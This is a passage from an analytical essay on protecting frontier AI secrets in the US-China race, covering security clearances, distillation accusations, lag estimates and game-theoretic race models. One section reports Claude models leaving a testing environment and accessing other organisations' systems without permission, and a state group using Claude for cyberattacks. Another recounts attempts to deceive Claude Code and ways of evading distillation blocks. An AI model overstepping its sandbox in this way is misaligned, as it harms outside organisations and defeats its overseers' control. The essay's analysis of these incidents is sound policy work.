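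Investigators vetting someone for a security clearance go through the applicant's criminal and financial records and may interview friends and relatives, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Some applicants take a polygraph. The government continues to monitor people after clearing them. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after Edward Snowden's leaks, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to accept that trusted insiders could be a threat. The NSA began requiring two people to approve sensitive actions, monitored staff for unusual behaviour and brought in independent audits.

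Counterintelligence officers can also warn a company about a spy before it notices anything. They may know from intercepted messages that a foreign service is interested in a laboratory, or recognise the name of someone who has befriended staff there. The Next Web reports that the White House has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as part of its response to distillation.

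### Should the state lock down the laboratories?

Aschenbrenner wants researchers to work under rules much like ISL5, RAND's strictest level. He also wants data centres to be as well guarded as the most secure military bases, whether they train models or run finished ones. The NSA would regularly try to break in. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights of an AGI even from companies that had done everything possible on their own, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10 percent.

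He accepts that this would slow research, and he explains well why companies won't do it voluntarily. If one company adopts rules that make it 10 percent slower, it falls behind its American competitors, while the whole country benefits from keeping the secret from China. A government could impose the same slowdown on every company.

A country with a 12-month lead that slowed down by 10 percent would lose a little over a month of that lead each year. That would be worthwhile if it prevented the theft of a single major insight. But Aschenbrenner chose 10 percent as an illustration, and rules as strict as ISL5 could slow work much more. He also compares keeping 90 percent of the speed with having "everything instantly stolen", but the United States would still have more chips after a theft.

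He argues more persuasively that although thousands of people may know roughly how a breakthrough works, only dozens at a given company need the details that make it work. He also notes that some trading firms keep strategies secret for years even though an employee could give them away in an hour. This shows that a private company can keep ideas from competitors even when they are quick to explain, but those firms are probably not the top priority of a major intelligence service.

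In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs towards AGI would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. He also expected American developers to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. The 24 months have now passed, and China is only months behind. Leaks could explain this, but so could independent discovery and distillation, and the public evidence does not settle how much each contributed.

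Clearing staff for a state project would be slow, because a standard government background check can take months or even years. AI Frontiers cites figures suggesting that nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, though these are based on where researchers took their first degrees, not on a count of staff at American companies. Even so, a rule that admitted only American citizens would exclude many of the people who produce AI insights. It also would not have stopped Theodore Hall, the American physicist who spied at Los Alamos.

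Others might leave by choice. Dean Ball, a policy researcher then at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, replied that the strictest rules need to cover only the small groups who work directly with the most sensitive parts of a frontier model. This approach works better for protecting weights than insights, because more people need to understand the insights.

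Aggregating the companies' secrets in a single project could also create a very attractive target. Suppose five companies each have a 10 percent chance of losing their secrets in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company loses its secrets is about 41 percent. A single project with the same 10 percent risk would have thefts less often, but a thief would get all five companies' secrets at once.

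If the companies know mostly the same things, combining them into a single project helps protect their secrets, because a thief would otherwise need to steal from only one of them. If each company has ideas the others lack, the average loss is the same whether or not they combine. In that case, the single project is worth creating only if it is more secure than the separate companies, even with China concentrating its efforts on it.

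Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written books about excessive government secrecy, makes a less drastic proposal in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025). He would leave low-risk models alone. The law would require developers of riskier models to keep their weights and new methods secret. The most dangerous models would need government-audited data centres and staff with security clearances, and the state would classify both the models and the methods for building them. Most companies could carry on as before. But an insight can be valuable long before anyone has built a dangerous model with it, so it might leak before the strict rules applied.

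Even a well-guarded project would have to let people use its models. Nevo said in 2025 that nobody knew how to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers could not extract its weights. Researchers have recovered part of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries.

### What Washington has done so far

The US government has become more involved, but it has not taken over security. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the phrase no longer implies a system beyond human abilities when it appears in official documents.

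The safety accord signed by Trump and six AI companies calls for four layers of control: monitoring of developers' models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions controls on biological and chemical risks and on models that break into other systems, but no commitment to protect model weights or insights from theft. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

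Ten days earlier, Trump had announced an "AI Force", which he compared to the Space Force, the military branch he created in his first term. He hinted that it would deal with bad behaviour in the industry but did not say it would protect secrets, according to Ma (2026), in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force'*. By October, officials were calling it the Super Intelligence Force. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said the OpenAI arrest showed why the force was important but did not explain what it would do. The FBI's director described protecting American AI as one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities.

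Companies have some reason to be wary of giving the government more access. Ma reports that the Commerce Department temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's most advanced models. A judge ruled that the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist the company as a supply-chain risk was illegal. Officials who inspect a laboratory's security may also learn things they could use against it in a dispute over contracts or rules.

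### How China guards its own researchers

China has concentrated on restricting travel by people who work in AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that Washington might detain executives to use in negotiations. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. Soon after, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

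These measures would make it harder for a foreign intelligence officer to meet a Chinese researcher at a conference. China also has broad powers over researchers who stay in the country under its counter-espionage law, which it widened in 2023 to cover any documents and data related to national security. An American company could not legally do most of this to its staff.

Chinese developers guard their models much less closely than their researchers. DeepSeek and Moonshot release the weights of leading models for free, and DeepSeek has published detailed accounts of its methods. Their unpublished work may still be worth stealing, especially ways of saving compute. Researchers kept at home by travel bans hear fewer new ideas, and the bans may lead researchers to choose foreign companies instead.

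### How AI helps thieves and defenders

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. With such help, a gang of ten may be able to carry out an operation that used to need 100 specialists. If so, a company protected against OC3 attackers will be less safe than it thinks.

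A company's own models can also cause security breaches. Mascellino reports four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a testing environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. The barriers that protect a laboratory from intruders may therefore also have to contain its models.

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws in their own software first, as Firefox's developers did with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They still have to repair the flaws they find, and an attacker needs only one that they missed. AI could also check activity logs more thoroughly than a security team can. It might take less than a year to catch an employee who repeatedly pastes confidential text into a notes application and uploads the results.

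A more lasting defence is formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, such as never revealing one user's memory to another. A proof can cover every possible input, while ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone tries. Such proofs used to take specialists years, but AI can now do much of the work. However, a proof is only as good as its assumptions about the hardware and its definition of "secure". It also doesn't stop insiders like Ding, who didn't need a flaw in Google's software because his job gave him access to the files.

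## How a technical lead shrinks without theft

A company could prevent all theft and still lose its lead. Competitors pick up most technical ideas legally, from papers, released models, new employees and the products themselves. They can also use distillation, which may violate a contract but doesn't require breaking into the company's systems.

### Papers, people and products

Chinese and American researchers read each other's papers. Kyle Chan told a House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in what Chinese laboratories publish. He added that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at top conferences such as NeurIPS in 2022. DeepSeek describes its methods in detail, while OpenAI kept the methods behind o1 secret, so American companies may lately have learned more from papers than Chinese companies have.

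Released weights spread ideas too. Anyone who downloads a model can study its design, adapt it and use it to write training data. The American company Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model independently but started its post-training with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The research group Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A small developer can therefore start close to the frontier for free, but this doesn't explain how Moonshot, which makes some of the best open-weight models, got close to it.

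When a researcher changes jobs, her old employer can sue over copied documents, but it can hardly prove that she avoided a dead end because she remembered it. Fewer researchers may now be moving from China to America and back. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found an 89 percent drop in the movement of AI talent to the United States, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Fewer people can therefore carry American methods to China, but more good research happens outside the United States.

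Rivals also learn what is possible from released products, as DeepSeek did from o1. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that once somebody has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it gets cheaper as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $33 million in a year, even if chip prices stayed the same. A rival may also have the same idea independently, as happened with public-key cryptography. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

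### What distillation copies

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of questions or tasks, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to predict the rest. The term used to mean, more narrowly, training a weaker model to match the probability that a stronger one gave to every possible next word. Those probabilities contain much more information than the chosen word alone. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal them, so buyers can collect only finished text, as the AI newsletter Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains.

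The most valuable text to distil is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because it shows how to solve a problem as well as the solution. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning, and Google began hiding Gemini's, probably for fear of distillation. A developer can also distil the way a model writes software or uses tools, and may improve quickly at a skill for which it has no training program.

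Distillation helps less with reinforcement learning, which now produces many of the biggest gains. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The attempts have to come from the model being trained, because another model's attempts follow different patterns and contain different mistakes. Distilled examples can still help at the start. If a model fails all 100 of its attempts, training has no correct answers to strengthen, but learning from distilled examples first can get the model to solve a few.

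Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that developers can do without even this help. DeepSeek's paper on R1 described a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently and with some odd results. Developers also have to create varied problems that a model cannot solve by cheating and build software that runs the whole process reliably, and they cannot get either from another model's answers.

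A stronger model can also help by grading a weaker model's work. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for this. Interconnects doubts that DeepSeek could have done so during a live training run, because its access to Claude was spread across so many accounts.

### The American accusations

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published an advisory on DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They called distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy and said it had greatly shortened development and cut its cost.

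The agencies describe an organised effort to avoid detection. According to the advisory, the companies bought access through cloud providers and resellers that hid who the customer was, and used proxies known as "transfer stations" to get around regional blocks. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions. If an American company blocked one route, software switched to another. The Chinese developers also checked the answers for signs of tampering.

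The agencies accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They say Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. MiniMax allegedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its own software work and tried to trick the assistant into believing it was a MiniMax product.

For each company, the advisory names American models and the skills the company wanted to copy, but it doesn't include the account records or logs behind the charges. Some of its dates also conflict with the models' release dates. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but Epoch AI dates R1 to January 2025, GPT-5 to August and Sonnet 4.5 to September. DeepSeek updated V3 and R1 that spring and could have used some of the other listed models for those updates, but not these two. These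 errors are a reason not to accept every detail without checking, though they don't show that the campaign never happened.

In February 2026, Anthropic had accused three of the companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |
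| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, using tools and computers |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and using tools |

Interconnects considers DeepSeek's share too small to have made a noticeable difference. It estimates that the other two companies together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. For comparison, one of the post-training datasets for Olmo 3, an open American model that the newsletter's author worked on, contained 20 billion tokens.

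Beijing rejected the advisory the next day. The Foreign Ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and said China's progress came from self-reliance, according to the Associated Press (Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too. It accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to act against Chinese companies, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

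The technique is common. Interconnects says that American academics and small developers worried for years about breaking the same terms of use, and that nobody took action against them. But this doesn't answer the complaint about false accounts and disguised customers. Thinking Machines could use Kimi without either, because Moonshot had released the model.

### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

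Nobody has produced a credible percentage for how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. The American agencies give the highest estimate, though not as a number, and Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* agrees that distillation has become essential to the rise of Chinese models. It cites Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, some of them about avoiding detection and many by researchers with military ties. These papers are evidence that Chinese researchers want to copy the reasoning of American models, but they don't measure how much this has improved Chinese models.

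Beren and Interconnects both think that distillation helps but is not crucial, and Kyle Chan told Congress that it does not fully explain Chinese progress. Beren points out that American companies pay human experts to write out solutions, and that China has plenty of experts who could do the same, though this would cost more than distillation. Beren and Interconnects both train models on other models' output, so they know the technique first-hand but also have some reason to defend it.

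If Chinese developers depended mainly on copying, their models should do worst on the tasks where they had the fewest examples to copy. A White House memorandum of April 2026 made a similar claim, that distilled models match the originals only on select tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true and cited the cyber abilities of Z.AI's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

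Later cyber tests supported the White House's position. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, whereas the best American models succeeded in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But Kimi K3 could also be weaker because its developer had less compute or less interest in cyberattacks.

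The delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 is better evidence that distillation matters, because it came after OpenAI and Anthropic had strengthened their defences. But the new American rule on computing abroad arrived in the same month and may have caused some of the delay. Distillation has probably saved Chinese companies months of work, especially on coding and tool use, without being the main source of their ability.

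### How many months behind is China?

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 cast doubt on the usual estimates of America's AI lead. American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). After the release, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

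The most careful public calculation comes from a pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests on one scale. For each test, the index assumes roughly that:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (c − d)))

Here *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the test's difficulty and *s* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. If *s* is 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty should score about 73 percent. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so hard tests can count for more than easy ones and no model has to take every test.

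This method gave Kimi K3 about 155.5 points, between two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to coding and to tasks models do on their own, the same approach gave a gap of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated the gap by overall judgement instead.

| Estimate | Chinese model | Months behind |
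|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best at each time | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 |
| scaling01, Epoch index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| thezvi, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | At least 4, probably about 6 |

The measured lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. If past trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch's. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, but none for cyber skills, biological skills or handling very long documents. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

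The scores are also imprecise. The 90 percent range for Kimi K3 runs from 153.9 to 158.2. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the width of that range equals almost four months of progress at the frontier.

A bigger weakness is that the calculation compares release dates. Anthropic's staff could start using a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch and nearly five months before Kimi K3 came out. American companies may have had other strong models that outsiders couldn't test. Scaling01 also suspects that more thorough American safety testing delays releases by about a month, which would make China look closer than it is.

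All the estimates in the table are backward-looking, so none gives the time China still needs. Based on the two companies' recent progress, scaling01 expected Moonshot to match Mythos Preview 8.6 months after its launch and Z.AI to match it after 8.8 months. The trend for Chinese models as a whole suggested 11 months. These forecasts assumed that Chinese progress would continue at its earlier pace, which the new chip rule and the blocks on distillation have made less likely. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

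### How much of a lead the algorithms provide

The growth rates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite are enough to estimate roughly how much time a country would lose if its rival obtained all its algorithms. Algorithms have been improving about threefold a year and the compute used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, so effective compute has been growing about 15-fold a year (3 × 5).

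Suppose the leader has five times as much compute as its rival and algorithms three times as efficient. Its advantage is also 15-fold, which the rival needs a year to make up. If the rival obtains the algorithms, only the fivefold advantage in compute remains. The general formula is:

lead in years = ln(leader's advantage) ÷ ln(rival's growth per year)

Here, ln is the natural logarithm. For a fivefold advantage, this gives 1.61 ÷ 2.71 = 0.59 years, or about seven months. Losing every algorithmic secret would therefore shorten the leader's 12-month lead by about five months.

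The result also depends on how fast the rival's compute grows. The last two rows assume that, under chip controls, it only doubles each year.

| What the rival has | Leader's advantage | Rival's growth per year | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own algorithms, fivefold compute growth | 15-fold | 15-fold | 12 months |
| The leader's algorithms, fivefold compute growth | 5-fold | 15-fold | 7 months |
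| Its own algorithms, compute only doubling | 15-fold | 6-fold | 18 months |
| The leader's algorithms, compute only doubling | 5-fold | 6-fold | 11 months |

With slower chip growth, the leader could lose all its algorithms and still have nearly as long a lead as before. The gap would also widen each year, because the leader's effective compute would still grow 15-fold.

The threefold rate is uncertain. EA Crux Project's *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)* gives a 95 percent interval of five to 14 months for the eight-month halving time behind it. That corresponds to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement a year. Within this range, and with everything else as in the first two rows, losing the algorithms shortens the lead by four to six months.

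The calculation also assumes that effective compute determines capability, that the rival can use the methods immediately, and that they work equally well on its smaller systems. Chinese models have done better than the calculation predicts. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 16 times the compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. That advantage should give OpenAI a one-year lead even with equal algorithms. But when Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, American models had first passed its score on Epoch's index only about seven months earlier. Efficient Chinese methods, distillation and tests that overstate Chinese models' abilities could all have contributed to the smaller gap.

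Aschenbrenner thinks algorithmic secrets are worth much more. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the coming breakthroughs would matter more than a data centre ten or 100 times larger. At a threefold annual rate, a tenfold gain takes just over two years and a hundredfold gain just over four. He could be right if automated research speeds up progress or one discovery makes older methods useless, but ordinary leaks would not give a rival years of progress at once.

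### Why chip controls protect what secrecy cannot

Chips have to be physically delivered, so they don't spread as easily as ideas. A rival that learns a better training method still needs chips to train each model, and more chips to run the finished models for customers or soldiers. Export controls on chips therefore protect the part of the lead that remains after the ideas have spread.

Chips also help a company find new ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that AI laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments, such as checking whether a method still works at a larger scale. Companies with little compute have a strong reason to invent efficient methods, as DeepSeek did, but they can test fewer of them. A country with more chips can probably replace lost secrets faster.

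Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcast ChinaTalk in early 2025 that export controls were never likely to stop a Chinese company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He thought they could stop it from getting a million, which would cost close to $100 billion and be much harder to hide. By an unconfirmed outside estimate, DeepSeek then had about 50,000 chips of several kinds. Some were H800s, released after the 2022 controls with slower connections between chips so that they could legally be sold to China. Engineers found ways to train models despite this limit, and the US government closed the loophole in 2023.

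Amodei was less worried about Chinese companies renting chips in foreign data centres, because the United States could cut off their access instantly. They would then keep only the models they had already trained, he said, and couldn't go on making "model after model" as a company that owns its chips can. The November 2026 licensing rule uses this control over remote access, but it doesn't affect models that Chinese companies have already trained or chips already in China.

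Distillation works against chip controls, because a Chinese company that buys answers from Claude is in effect using Anthropic's chips. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that the spread of distillation could make the controls less effective. Interconnects argues that getting forbidden access to a model is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips, so limits on chip sales should achieve more than attempts to stop distillation.

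Early reports suggest that the November rule and the blocks on distillation are together slowing Chinese developers. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says they are delaying major models at DeepSeek and Z.AI. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a clampdown on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. Moonshot's forecast of a slower release schedule, which The Business Times reported, applies only if it loses all its computing abroad.

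This evidence is thin. Much of it is forecasts from unnamed people, and the rule had been in force for barely a week when The Business Times published its report. A delayed release also doesn't have to mean slower progress. If Moonshot released models half as often but improved each one twice as much, it would fall behind between releases and then catch up. Test results for the Chinese models of 2027 should show more clearly how much the rule has slowed their developers.

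## Why a race could make developers less careful: models and experiments

A developer with a lead can use some of it for safety work, but if a rival is close behind, the developer may decide it cannot spare the time. Researchers have studied this choice with mathematical models and, more recently, with games in which people or language models play the competitors. Many of the mathematical models build on one in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

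### How careful the leader can afford to be

Armstrong and colleagues imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. Precautions slow a team down:

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins and deploys its AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster. If the winner chose 0.4, there is a 60 percent chance of a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

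A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the two teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader chooses a safety level s. The follower can overtake only by setting its own safety below s − D, so it compares two outcomes:

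- If it overtakes, its AI works with a probability of just under s − D. Its own success is worth 1, so it can expect a value of just under s − D.
- If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e) × s to the follower.

Overtaking doesn't pay if s − D is no more than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to e × s ≤ D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses the highest s that meets this condition:

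leader's safety = D ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The follower could win with a safety level just under 0.2, which would be worth just under 0.2 to it. Staying behind is worth 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the follower could have expected almost 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.3 from staying behind.

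| Enmity | Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

Doubling the lead cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent, and lowering the enmity to 0.2 eliminates the risk without any change in the lead. In these examples, the follower never deploys anything, and the leader takes risks only because the follower could overtake it.

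The formula measures the lead by how much safety a follower would have to give up to draw level, not in months. With an enmity of 0.5, if complete safety takes a year of extra work, a six-month lead counts as 0.5 and the leader can be completely safe. If complete safety takes three years, the same six months counts as 0.17, and the chance of disaster is 67 percent. Nobody knows how long it would take to make a superintelligence safe, so the formula can't turn an estimate of how far China is from the frontier into a level of risk.

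Enmity is just as hard to measure. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship, as Aschenbrenner does, might put it close to 1, while someone who thinks a disaster would kill everyone might put it much lower, because almost any outcome with survivors would be better. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. It allows for the possibility that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be worse than losing to the rival, and argues that self-interest could then lead countries to agree to a moratorium.

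### When knowing more about a rival raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. They gave each team a random capability between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
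|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know its own capability hesitates to cut corners, because it may ruin a victory it would have had anyway. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak. Such a team is unlikely to win, because it can do so only if its rival is also weak. When both capabilities are public, even two strong teams cut corners if they are close together. Close races are more common than races between two weak teams, so in the first two rows public knowledge is more dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability. In the last row, where enmity is lower and skill matters less, public knowledge is safer.

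Espionage can therefore affect safety in two ways. Stealing an algorithmic insight shortens the lead, but merely learning how far the rival has got may also make both sides less careful, even though the lead stays the same.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, luck matters too:

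chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × A))

Here, A is how far a state's score is above its rival's, exp is the exponential function, and *m* is the race's decisiveness. With an advantage of 0.2, a state has a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6 and 98 percent if *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because when luck mostly determines the winner, cutting corners helps a state little and both states stay careful.

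Luck also changes the effect of information. In the researchers' main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches about 6, and riskier after that. The difference can be small. If luck plays no part, the original formulas put the risk in that example at about 49.5 percent whether knowledge is public or private.

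Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are searching for an idea that works and high when they are improving an existing technology. By that standard, a race to add compute to a known method is more dangerous than a race to find a completely new method.

The evidence offered for the model includes historical cases, such as the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile production, and the US Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. The American atomic bomb project also began partly from fear of a German bomb, which Germany never built. Both cases suggest that governments respond to the lead they believe a rival has. They are weaker evidence about safety, because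 they mostly show how fast a state armed itself, not which precautions it dropped.

### When safety is cheap

These models rest on the safety-speed trade-off. It is easy to see what happens if the trade-off is weaker. Suppose each unit of safety costs a team *k* points of its score instead of one:

leader's safety = D ÷ (k × e), up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, halving how much safety slows development doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. If safety doesn't slow development at all, the leader is completely safe however small its lead.

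Some safety work, such as making a model follow instructions reliably, also improves the product, so a developer might do it even in a close race. A trade-off between safety and speed is much more plausible when a developer holds back a finished model for months of tests.

Making safety easier to achieve may not make a race safer, though. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. If engineers make a powerful version less dangerous, a state that had been holding it back may decide to use it. Suppose both states use a weak version with a 5 percent risk of disaster because the powerful one carries a 20 percent risk. Researchers then reduce the larger risk to 12 percent. If both states switch to the powerful version as a result, the safety research has raised the risk of each deployment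 from 5 to 12 percent.

This cannot happen in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams choose their level of safety directly and making safety easier to achieve never leads the leading team to choose less of it. Which account is right depends on whether fear of an accident is holding developers back. If they would deploy their most powerful system anyway, making it safer simply reduces the risk.

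Warnings can backfire in a similar way. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) considers a laboratory that finds evidence that its model has a dangerous ability and can choose to publish it. If it publishes, its rival learns that the danger is real, which is a reason to slow down. But dangerous abilities appear more often in advanced projects, so the rival also learns that the laboratory has probably reached a milestone. For example, if the rival had put the chance of that at 40 percent, and 80 percent of laboratories with such a finding have reached the milestone, the warning doubles its estimate. If the rival thinks it can still catch up, it may go faster.

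### More competitors

Adding teams usually raises the risk. When capabilities are public and enmity and maximum capability are both 0.5, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives a 67 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 83 percent for five. The researchers suggest encouraging teams to merge. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because a larger field is then more likely to include a strong team that will win without reducing its safety precautions.

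Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, firms divide scarce resources, such as money and staff, between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to bring disaster when it arrives. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off if any firm achieves AGI. No single firm can prevent that by dropping out.

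On this account, competition among American companies adds to the danger whatever China does, and merging the companies into one national project would reduce that danger. But a government project might convince Beijing that the United States was seeking a military advantage, and the added enmity could cancel out the benefit of having fewer competitors.

### When the follower can cause the disaster

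*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that only the winner's precautions matter. That would be reasonable if the first superintelligence ended the contest at once, but not if many developers deploy powerful models, since any of them could have an accident.

Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore tried a version in which overall safety is a weighted average of both states' precautions. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because its precautions slow only itself and it gets only part of their benefit. If both states' precautions count equally, neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, safety falls to 55 percent of its previous level.

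Stafford and colleagues raise a bigger problem for the idea that a long lead makes a race safe. When enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. When enmity is high and the follower is fairly strong, it may gamble on an unsafe system because that is its only chance of winning. In that case, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader.

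The two models have different results because the follower can do different things in each. In the first, the leader keeps just enough of an advantage to make overtaking unattractive, so a reckless follower never deploys its AI. In the second, the follower can deploy while it is behind and cause the disaster itself. If Chinese developers were desperate enough to deploy while behind, a longer American lead might give American companies more time to test but also make a Chinese accident more likely.

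### Races that go on

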